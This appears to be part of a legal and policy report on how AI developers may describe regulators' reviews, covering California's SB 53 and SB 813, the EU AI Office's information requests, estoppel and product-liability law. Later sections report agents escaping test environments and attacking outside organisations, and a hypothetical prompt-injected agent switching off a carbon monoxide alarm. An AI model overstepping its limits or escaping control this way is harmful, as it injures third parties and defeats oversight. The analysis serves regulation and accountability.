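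A developer that falsely claimed officials had approved its framework would probably break the first ban, because the framework is the company's account of how it manages catastrophic risk. It would more directly break the second ban if it said "government testers confirmed that we followed our framework" when the testers had only measured the model's abilities.

The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. Suppose an engineer tells a conference that AISI "signed off" a model's safeguards because a colleague misdescribed the results to her. She may have spoken in good faith and made a reasonable mistake. A marketing department that published the same words a month later, with AISI's report on file, would have much less excuse.

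According to an analysis of the bill published by the California Legislature, the civil penalty applies to a large developer that makes a prohibited statement. A smaller frontier developer is also subject to the ban but could break it without facing that penalty, although ordinary consumer law would still apply. Legislators narrowed the ban late in the bill's passage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025).

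Anthropic has argued that the law should explicitly forbid developers from lying about their compliance with their own frameworks. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that such a ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since executives who don't discuss the subject can't mislead anyone about it.

This objection has some force for interviews and blog posts, but less for the transparency reports that large developers must publish, which have to state the extent to which "third-party evaluators were involved". A company therefore can't always avoid the problem by not mentioning outside testers. It has to describe their role accurately, and "independently evaluated" would be a poor description of four days spent on one kind of test.

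### How OpenAI and Anthropic describe official contact

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, claims no official review or approval. OpenAI describes the document as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws, which is a statement about its own intentions. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the framework explains how the company's practices "align with" emerging legal requirements, which is vaguer and harder to test than a claim to comply.

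OpenAI writes that its process for assessing severe risks "where appropriate, incorporates feedback from" academics, industry bodies, the US government, the European Commission and others. This could mislead a hurried reader, because it doesn't establish that the European Commission commented on this framework or was satisfied with anything. The feedback might have been a general remark about cyberattacks. OpenAI could make the sentence much more informative by adding what each body commented on and when.

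OpenAI mentions outside certification where a recognised scheme exists, listing ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits, which both concern information security. If it also had official approval for how it handles catastrophic risks, it would presumably have said so in the same document.

The phrase "our framework" has also become ambiguous at OpenAI. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under California law and the public summary of a longer document under the EU Code. The older Preparedness Framework also remains in force and may define catastrophic risk differently. A customer who read that the AI Office had received "OpenAI's framework" might assume that officials had studied the public document, when they had received the longer one.

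Announcements about testing can mislead by putting two true statements side by side. When Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it announced that the American and British AI safety institutes had jointly tested the model before deployment. It then said that it had also evaluated the model for catastrophic risks and decided that its existing level of protection remained appropriate. Anthropic clearly presented the decision as its own, but a hasty reader could think that the two institutes had agreed with it.

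Companies are more guarded when they address investors, who can sue over a false statement in a registration document. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, and that it would have the option to sell shares "after the SEC completes its review". This is a good model for writing about official review because it refers to a real, unfinished procedure without suggesting what the regulator thinks.

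Anthropic made its IPO filing public on 26 October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. Anthropic also warned that its positions on safety could expose it to "disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

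It can be difficult to decide whether a statement about risk is misleading. Readers disagree, for example, about how frank Anthropic's IPO filing is. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* emphasises that nearly a third of the document is about risks, including "existential" ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". A court applying California's ban could find every sentence accurate and still have to decide whether the emphasis was misleading.

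### Using a tester's name

A public body can also restrict how companies use its name. For decades, NIST, which houses CAISI, has had such rules for companies that send it instruments to test or calibrate. These companies may not use the results to suggest that NIST approves or recommends a product. A result applies only to the instrument tested, at the time of the test, and the company may not imply that it covers similar ones.

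These terms would suit AI testing well, since a model can change while its name stays the same. But NIST wrote them for its measurement services, so they may not cover a model that CAISI tests under a voluntary agreement. An equivalent clause in the agreement would remove the doubt. The clause could also require the developer to link to the full results whenever it mentions the test, which would make selective quotation easier to detect.

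A complete ban on naming the tester would go too far. Customers have a legitimate interest in knowing that AISI found a weakness in a product, and California requires large developers to describe the role outside evaluators played.

### Five sentences about the AI Office

A hypothetical developer has signed the EU Code and sent the AI Office version 3 of its framework on time. An official emails the developer two questions about its biology tests, and the developer answers them. The AI Office says nothing more. The developer's publicity department proposes five sentences for a web page aimed at customers.

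| Proposed sentence | Verdict | Why | A better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We sent our framework to the AI Office." | Safe | It is true, and describes only what the developer did | "We sent version 3 of our framework to the AI Office in March, as the Code requires." |
| "We answered the AI Office's questions about our framework." | Fairly safe | It is true, but readers may assume that the answers satisfied the official | "We answered two questions about our biology tests. The AI Office has not told us its view." |
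| "The AI Office has reviewed our framework." | Risky | The developer knows only that an official asked about one part, and many readers will hear "passed" | Use the better version of the previous sentence |
| "The AI Office has raised no objection to our framework." | Very risky | It is literally true, but presents silence as a favourable result | Leave it out |
| "Our framework is approved by the AI Office." | False | The AI Office has not approved it, and the law provides for no such approval | None |

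In the EU, the fifth sentence would fall under the automatic ban if the page were aimed at consumers. For the third and fourth, an authority would have to show that the page was likely to mislead the average consumer and affect a decision such as whether to buy. The authority could ask a sample of customers what they thought the AI Office had concluded. If a third of them said the AI Office had found the framework adequate, the developer would have trouble defending the page.

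Context can change these verdicts. Even the first sentence becomes risky under the heading "Safety you can trust", next to the European flag and a green tick, and a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page would probably not remove the risk. The third sentence would be much less risky in a letter to a bank's lawyers with the official's emails attached, because the lawyers could see how little the review had covered.

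The developer also has to keep the page up to date. Suppose that in June the AI Office writes that the framework has no adequate conditions for halting development. "The AI Office has not told us its view", which was the most careful wording on the page in March, would then be false. "We sent our framework to the AI Office" would still be true, but a customer would also want to know about the reply.

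## What legal weight does a regulator's statement carry?

In court, a regulator's favourable statement is usually one piece of evidence among others. It seldom stops the regulator from taking action later, and it rarely defeats a claim by someone injured by the developer's product. A customer who relied on the statement will also find it very hard to recover losses from the regulator. The exceptions depend mostly on how definite the statement was and whether a statute gives it special legal effect.

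### Can a developer hold a regulator to its word?

EU law protects "legitimate expectations". If an EU authority leads a company to expect certain treatment, a court may hold the authority to it. The Court of Justice requires the authority's assurances to be precise, unconditional and consistent, and to come from an authorised and reliable source. The authority must also have been free to give them, since an official cannot promise to ignore a clear rule. A company has no claim if a prudent business would have foreseen the change in treatment.

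The Court applied these principles strictly in *Schenker* (2013). Austrian freight forwarders had agreed on prices after an Austrian court accepted their arrangement as a "minor cartel" under national law, and a law firm had advised them that it was lawful. They could still be fined for breaking EU competition law, because the Austrian decision concerned only national law and national authorities had no power to rule that a company had complied with the EU rules. A developer that relies on one authority's comment as a defence against another authority is likely to fail for similar reasons.

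The European Commission came closer to assuring signatories of its Code. In a general Q&A, it wrote that if companies did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office "will not consider them to have broken their commitments" and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". On a separate page about how to sign, the Commission was more guarded, writing that the Office "will not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments.

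The two texts probably date from the same month, which suggests that the Commission did not make a promise and then retreat from it. The signing page describes the Code as published "only recently on July 10, 2025" and asks existing providers to sign before 1 August. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) is dated 17 July. The Q&A still contained the stronger promise when the Commission last updated it, on 20 July 2026. The Commission may have edited the signing page without announcing it, but no public evidence shows that it did.

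The Q&A is also broader in scope, covering breaches of the Act as well as the Code, while the signing page mentions only the Code. Suppose a signatory released a model in October 2025 but did not finish its security measures until March 2026, and the Commission tried to fine it in 2027 for the delay. The company could quote the Q&A, which is fairly precise and comes from the authority in charge. The Commission could reply that its assurances weren't consistent, because the wording on another of its pages was "not necessarily". A court might well sympathise with the company if it had been working steadily towards compliance.

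The same company would have almost no argument to make about a gap still open in September 2026, because the Q&A limits the promise to the first year and says the Commission will enforce full compliance, with fines, from 2 August 2026.

The promise also gave companies less than it seemed to, because the Commission could not have taken enforcement action during the first year anyway. Its guidelines on general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025) explained that its enforcement powers did not yet apply, although companies' duties did. The law firm Skadden (2025) read the guidelines as informally acknowledging that companies might need a grace period, but noted that the Commission had announced no formal delay. A judge deciding an injured person's claim could therefore find that a developer broke the Act in that year, even though the Commission had promised not to reproach it.

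Signatories may hope for a lower fine later, because under the guidelines the Commission "may" treat commitments that a company has implemented in line with the Code as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. The Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will set fines, it cannot depart from them without a good reason. But the word "may" leaves the Commission wide discretion, and a company that has signed the Code without implementing it cannot rely on this rule.

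The Act gives harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, a stronger legal effect than the Code. A company that follows such a standard has a presumption of conformity, which an authority alleging a breach must rebut. The guidelines describe the Code as a temporary tool until these standards exist, and following it creates no such presumption. As Crowell & Moring point out, only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

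Informal remarks will probably cause more disputes than published ones. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical compliance dialogues with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026. If the responsible official wrote in an email that "this test satisfies Article 55", that might create a legitimate expectation, but a friendly comment at the end of a meeting almost certainly would not.

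### Estoppel in the United States

Under the American doctrine of estoppel, a party can be barred from going back on what it said if somebody reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. Private parties regularly win estoppel arguments against each other, but they almost never win them against the federal government.

*Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984) shows the risk of relying on informal advice about government rules. A nonprofit that provided home nursing asked the insurance company that handled its Medicare payments whether it could claim certain salaries that a separate federal grant already covered. The insurer wrongly said several times that it could, and the government demanded about $71,000 back. The Supreme Court refused to stop the government. It reasoned that the nonprofit had lost only money it had never been entitled to, and that it should not have relied on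 an intermediary's oral advice when it could have sought a written answer from the agency. The Court added that anyone who deals with the government is expected to know the law.

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Navy staff gave him out-of-date information, so he took extra work and lost six months of benefits. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out only money that Congress has authorised, so an official's mistake cannot create a right to a payment that the statute forbids. The Court noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed, but it declined to rule out estoppel altogether.

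*Richmond* concerned a claim for public money, whereas a developer would usually want to avoid a penalty. Courts are more willing to protect people who relied on an agency's statements when they face punishment. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), prosecutors charged a company with discharging waste into a river without a permit. The company said the responsible agency had for years read the law as covering only waste that obstructed shipping. The Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to show that the agency's published position had misled it. A developer would have a similar argument if an agency had told it in written guidance that a practice was lawful.

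State law can also be more favorable to people who relied on a government's position. In *City of Long Beach v. Mansell* (1970), California's Supreme Court held the state and a city to their long treatment of some coastal land as private property, on which thousands of people had built homes. The court asked whether the injustice to the residents outweighed the harm to public policy. A developer could try this argument against California's attorney general, but it would be weak if it relied on a document like the OpenAI memorandum, in which he reserved all his rights.

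Under either system, a statement binds a regulator most easily when the statement answers a specific question in writing and the regulator has the power to decide that question, but most comments on safety frameworks meet neither condition.

### Why compliance is usually evidence and not a defence

An injured person who sues a developer took no part in any discussions between the developer and its regulator. In most American states, she can argue that the developer was negligent even if it obeyed every applicable rule. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of judge-made law, complying with a statute or regulation does not prevent a finding of negligence if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions.

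Legislators normally set a minimum, and they cannot foresee every danger. A company also learns things about its own product that no official knows. A developer might publish a framework and follow it exactly, as California requires, and still ignore a simple fix that its engineers had recommended. If the law excused the developer because it had met that requirement, no developer would have to do more than the minimum.

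A jury may still give compliance considerable weight. Compliance is better evidence when the rule addressed the danger that caused the injury and a competent authority checked the product carefully. A statement that a regulator did not object to a framework is less direct evidence, because the court first has to work out what the regulator looked at.

Two Supreme Court cases about the medical device maker Medtronic show that the legal effect of an official decision can depend heavily on what kind of decision it is. In the first, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker's wire through premarket notification. A federal statute bars states from imposing safety requirements different from, or in addition to, the federal ones on medical devices, and Medtronic argued that a verdict for Lohr would be such a requirement.

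In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient's claims over a pacemaker wire go ahead. The FDA had reviewed whether the wire was equivalent to older ones and had not required Medtronic to use any particular design. It had also told the company that clearing the wire did not mean it endorsed the wire's safety. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 20 hours reviewing a notification of this kind, compared with 1,200 hours for a full approval.

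*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during an operation. This device had gone through the full approval procedure, in which the FDA weighs benefits against risks. After approval, the manufacturer needs the agency's permission to change the design, manufacturing process or label in ways that affect safety. The Court barred the Riegels' claims by eight votes to one, because a jury that found the design unsafe would in effect have required a design different from the one the FDA had approved. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements.

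Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought Congress had not meant to take away injured patients' remedies when it passed a law to protect them from dangerous devices. Her objection would be stronger for AI, where methods for testing safety are much less settled.

*Riegel* depended on the statute at least as much as on the quality of the FDA's examination, so a thorough approval does not always protect a company. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The Supreme Court let her verdict stand even though the FDA had approved the drug and its label. Congress had not written a clause for drugs like the one for medical devices, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning on its own.

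*Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) is the closest of these cases to a non-objection. A woman fell from a motorboat and died when the propeller struck her, and her husband argued that the engine should have had a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied such guards and decided not to require them. The Court unanimously allowed the claim because an agency's decision not to impose a rule does not mean that a product is safe enough without one.

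American authorities do not approve frontier models, and neither SB 53 nor the White House accord gives developers the kind of protection from state tort claims that Medtronic had in *Riegel*. Compliance with either is therefore likely to be, at most, evidence of reasonable care.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property, unless she used the property only for work. It also covers lost or corrupted data, but only if she never used the data for work. Hugging Face, as a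 company, could not have used the directive to claim for the July 2026 attack.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the relevant safety requirements and any recall or other intervention by an authority. A favourable government test may also count, but the directive gives it no special status.

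Under the directive, if a victim shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. It is uncertain whether courts will treat the Act's duties on systemic risk as requirements of this kind. A manufacturer that shows it complied gets no such presumption in its favour. It has a defence only if compliance with a legal requirement itself caused the defect. A voluntary code would hardly count as a legal requirement, since a developer could have chosen another way to comply with the Act.

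Government tests could matter more for another defence, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states may restrict this defence. A developer could not use it if AISI had already published a report on the defect. If AISI had tested the model and found nothing, that would give the developer some support, but the developer would still have to show that nobody else could have found the defect.

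### Does California's SB 813 create a safe harbour?

California legislators considered giving developers much stronger protection, but removed it from the bill. The first substantial version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have given "civil immunity" for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill would instead have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). An injured person would have needed to produce evidence to overcome that presumption.

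The bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption disappeared when legislators dropped the plan for certification. Under the law Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will instead designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but developers do not have to hire them.

SB 813, as signed, contains no safe harbour. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law also rules out liability "solely" for failing to meet such a standard, and it does not amount to a state endorsement of any model.

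Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the exact meaning of the clause unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That is a reasonable reading, but the clause makes an audit relevant whatever the auditor found, so it doesn't favour developers in particular. A report that praised the developer's controls would help the developer, while one that listed serious problems still unfixed at the time of the accident would help the victim. Under a companion law, AB 1405, audit reports must describe deficiencies, remedies and the limits of the audit, so they should usually contain evidence useful to both sides.

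The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected in August that the bill had no clear procedure for deciding which standards count as "identified". It also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits in case they were sued, and asked legislators to make clear that not having an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The final text protects companies that have failed to meet a standard but does not mention companies that never had an audit, so a victim's lawyer may well use the lack of an audit against a company in front of a jury.

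The alliance also warned that a state designation can itself "convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public". This is a fair concern, because a jury might take "state-designated auditor" to mean that the state had examined the model. An executive order that Newsom signed in September gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for designating auditors, so no court has yet had to apply the clause to an audit by a designated auditor.

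### The Cologne court and Meta AI

In May 2025, a German court used a regulator's statement to support its own conclusion in a case about data protection, not AI safety. Meta planned to train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram, and a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop it.

Meta's European headquarters are in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is its main privacy regulator. Two days before the judgment, the Commission published a statement on Meta's plan. It had reviewed the plan and made recommendations, and Meta had responded with changes such as clearer notices and an easier way for users to object. The Commission required Meta to report in October on how well its safeguards were working, but it did not declare the training lawful.

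The court rejected the application on 23 May. After a provisional review, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the data, that the company could not achieve its aim as effectively by less intrusive means, and that its measures had reduced the effect on users. The court noted that its assessment agreed with the view of the Irish regulator, which had announced no action against Meta and would monitor the training.

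The judges themselves weighed the interests of Meta and its users, and did not treat the Irish statement as binding. But they evidently found it reassuring that the responsible authority had studied the plan and chosen not to intervene. The statement deserved some weight because it covered the same data, company and law as the lawsuit, and was two days old. It would deserve much less weight in a later case about whether the safeguards had worked, because the regulator was still waiting for evidence of that.

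A comment by the AI Office could play a similar role in an urgent case over a model's release. Judges who have only days to decide a technical dispute will look for a competent authority's view. This gives developers a strong reason to obtain even a cautious statement before a launch, and gives opponents reason to ask exactly what the authority examined.

### Can people who relied on a statement sue the regulator?

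English law has allowed claims for careless statements since *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964). An advertising agency lost money after a bank gave a favourable reference for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to the person who relies on it. The agency still lost the case because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility".

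Another problem is that almost anybody might rely on a public statement. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), investors bought shares in a company after reading audited accounts that turned out to be wrong. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed these investors no duty, because the law required an audit to help shareholders supervise the company's management, not to help people decide whether to buy shares. AISI could similarly say that it publishes its tests to inform policy and improve safety, not to advise a particular hospital on what to buy.

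*Yuen Kun Yeu v. Attorney General of Hong Kong* (1987) is the case closest to the situation of a customer who trusts an official list. Savers lost their deposits when a registered finance company collapsed. They argued that they had taken registration as a sign that the company was safe, and that the official in charge of registration should have known it was unsound. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Hong Kong, held that the official owed them no duty of care.

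Courts are more willing to help people who suffer physical injury. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), a passenger was hurt when a home-built light aircraft crashed after an inspector had certified it as fit to fly. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care. But the aircraft could not lawfully have flown without the certificate, whereas a developer can release a model whatever AISI finds. A claimant would have a stronger case if AISI had answered a written question from her, knowing how she would use the answer, and had included no disclaimer. If she relied on the FCA, she would also have to overcome a statute that protects it from most claims for damages unless it acted in bad faith.

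The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims "arising out of" misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple bought a house after a federal agency had inspected and appraised it. Cracks soon appeared, and they sued over the careless appraisal. The Supreme Court held that the exclusion covers careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones, so the couple recovered nothing. A company that bought an AI system because of a faulty CAISI report would probably lose a suit against the government for the same reason.

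The exclusion does not bar every claim in which officials also made a mistaken statement. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), a federal agency had agreed to supervise the building of a woman's house and failed to notice many defects. The Supreme Court allowed her claim because the agency's fault was poor supervision rather than bad information. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine that federal officials had licensed and released. His family could sue to the extent that officials had skipped steps the law required, because the Act's protection for policy judgements does not cover a decision to ignore a mandatory check.

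CAISI's tests are voluntary, so the law requires few steps that it could skip. If Congress made testing compulsory and specified the method, *Berkovitz* would matter much more. A California statute similarly makes public bodies, including state agencies, immune from claims over their employees' misrepresentations.

### An invented lawsuit

A developer sells an AI agent that manages heating and alarms in large buildings. In March 2028, an attacker hides instructions in an email to a landlord in Sacramento. The agent reads the email and switches off a carbon monoxide alarm, and a tenant suffers brain damage from a faulty boiler. She sues the developer for negligence, arguing that the agent should never have been able to switch off an alarm after reading messages from strangers.

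The developer cites two official documents. In a 2026 letter, the attorney general did not object to the developer's restructuring and noted that it had a safety committee. In a 2027 report, CAISSI reported that the developer's model resisted 96 of 100 attempts to hijack it.

The judge might keep the letter from the jury, because the attorney general was considering a charity's assets and control of the company. The developer could try to use the letter only to show that a safety committee existed, but the tenant's lawyers would then ask for the committee's minutes and might learn that it had never discussed the agent.

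The CAISSI report is far more relevant, and American courts often admit findings from official investigations if they appear trustworthy. The developer would argue that it had submitted its model to demanding outside tests and that the model did well. The tenant would point out that the testers examined an earlier version, which had no control over alarms. She could also use the four failures, which the developer had known about for a year before the accident. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 50 emails has an 87% chance of getting at least one through.

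The report could therefore do the developer more harm than good, unless the developer could show that it acted on the findings. Evidence that it told landlords to keep alarms out of the agent's control would probably help it more than the 96 successes.

If the landlord, who bought the agent after reading the report, sued CAISSI, *Neustadt* would very likely bar the claim, even if the testers had miscounted. The attorney general's letter about the restructuring would hardly prevent him from suing the developer over the accident.

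The tenant's position would be much worse if Congress had created a procedure like the one in *Riegel*. If a federal agency had approved this version of the agent, including its control over alarms, and a statute barred states from imposing different requirements, the developer could ask the judge to dismiss the claim before a jury heard it. The tenant would have to show that the agent departed from what the agency had approved.

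## What happens when a regulator questions or criticises a developer in public?

A regulator can hurt a developer without fining or suing it, because many people take an official question as a sign of guilt. The European Commission's AI Office began sending formal questions to AI companies in August 2026, and by early December it does not seem to have announced that any of them had broken the law. Several news outlets still reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to attribute any change at either company to the questions, since both had already started responding to the incidents that prompted them.

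### The AI Office's questions, August to November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' attacks on outside organisations before the attacks became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 31 July an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", which it gained the power to do two days later.

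Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first use of that power to 24 August and reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he has probably seen some of the letters. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which includes an interview about the requests, appeared on 26 August.

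In that interview Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described two sets of questions. One set, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. It covered how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

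Many reports merged the safety and copyright questions. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an agency story in The Star, reported that more than 30 companies had received questions, mostly about safety and copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) used the same figure for both subjects. Arab 48 used it for safety alone. Euractiv and Mondaq use it for copyright, so the safety questions probably went to fewer companies. The Commission has not published how many.

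Receiving the copyright questions is mild evidence of a problem with copyright or transparency, because they went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. The safety questions are much weaker evidence of a problem. Virkkunen told Euractiv that those questions did not go to every provider because officials had already been in close contact with some, so a developer may have avoided them through good relations with officials.

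In an interview reported on 12 October in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms as recipients of the AI Office's requests. Two days later, at a summit in Dublin, she said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) the same day. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported that the requests concerned the summer's hacking incidents and that the AI Office sent them after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

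These reports most likely describe the August letters, not a new round. The three subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin are the same as in August. Speaking to Portuguese journalists in Lisbon on 9 November, she described only two rounds, one in August to all the main AI companies and one on 6 November to OpenAI and Anthropic. The detail about insufficient disclosures fits this reading less well, and it is still possible that there was a separate letter in between.

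The November questions were much more specific. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. A spokesperson said, in an account Uuk summarised, that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. By then, every company had answered the August questions, and officials were analysing the replies.

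Officials may never decide whether either company's precautions were good enough. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to such activity. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If a court agreed with Scannell, the companies would avoid a fine, but customers would learn nothing from the ruling about the companies' safety practices.

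### "Investigation" or "request"?

Euronews said in its summary line that the EU "is investigating" the two companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, had a similar headline but credited Euronews for the claim, said her publication had not verified it, and noted that Virkkunen had named no company in Dublin. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, left out these cautions and wrote that the Commission had opened an investigation and that Virkkunen had confirmed this in Dublin.

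The August letters had received similar treatment. A Ukrainian news site headlined its story *More than 30 AI companies were covered by the European Commission's first inspections*. The word "inspections" suggests that officials visited the companies and went through their files, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had spoken only of requests for information.

Other outlets kept closer to what officials had said than some specialists in European technology policy did. The hardware magazine Hardwareluxx reported in *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* that the Commission had only asked for information and had found no breach. The Austrian regional paper Kleine Zeitung, in *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?*, called the requests a first step towards possible investigations and added that Google had received one too.

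In everyday English, an official who sends someone a list of questions is investigating, so "investigating" reasonably describes what the AI Office did. Mondaq also calls requests for information a preliminary investigative tool. But Virkkunen distinguished these requests from investigations. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that it is also possible to start investigations. Her usage is the relevant one for an investor who wants to know whether the Commission has opened proceedings, and in that sense the Commission apparently had not started an investigation.

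According to Punto Informatico, the incidents Virkkunen described to the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October involved Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A reader who saw only OpenAI and Anthropic in the headlines might think better of the others, much as people in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments found headlines without a warning slightly more credible.

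Virkkunen criticised developers as well as questioning them. In Dublin she said that companies were not investing enough time and resources in testing their models (Kleine Zeitung) and that the summer's incidents undermined trust in AI and threatened public safety (ECO, *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno*, 2026). She also told the German news agency Deutsche Presse-Agentur that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (Inside IT).

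She had some expert support for this. The European Commission had convened the panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control, and its members told her that leading laboratories had inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. Her remarks are therefore reasonable evidence about the industry, but don't help much in comparing one developer's framework with another's. She also made them while her staff were still reading the companies' answers.

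### How much did the Commission know?

In Lisbon, Virkkunen admitted that the Commission did not have a complete picture of the incidents. She said OpenAI and Anthropic had sent the reports the law requires, but officials had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She thought the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

This can be consistent with what officials had said in July, when both companies had briefed them before the news broke. Those briefings concerned the attacks on Hugging Face and three other organisations, and dozens more incidents at OpenAI came out later. A regulator that knows a great deal about one widely discussed incident may still know nothing about others.

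The Commission also started from a weak position. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that the Commission depended on developers to volunteer access to their models. OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had made no such offer after four or five meetings about Mythos. Only AISI had been able to test Mythos directly.

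A reader should therefore be careful about what they infer from public criticism or its absence. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions partly because their incidents were already well known. A developer that kept poor records, and so never noticed an escape, would have had no incident to report and might have received no further questions. If Virkkunen is right about the companies' blind spots, some of the least careful developers could appear to have the fewest incidents.

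### Letters and probes in the United States

American officials tend to be blunter. In December 2025, more than 40 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They warned that some of this behaviour might break state law, and asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to letting outsiders test models before release and publish the results without the developer's permission. In their August 2026 letter to OpenAI, fifteen attorneys general went further and demanded that the company stop a particular kind of testing.

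A joint public letter from state attorneys general does not legally require a developer to do anything, but it puts pressure on the developer because it attracts publicity and each signatory can sue under state law. The number of signatures indicates how widely officials share a concern, but not how many offices examined the matter themselves, because one office usually drafts the letter and the others add their names.

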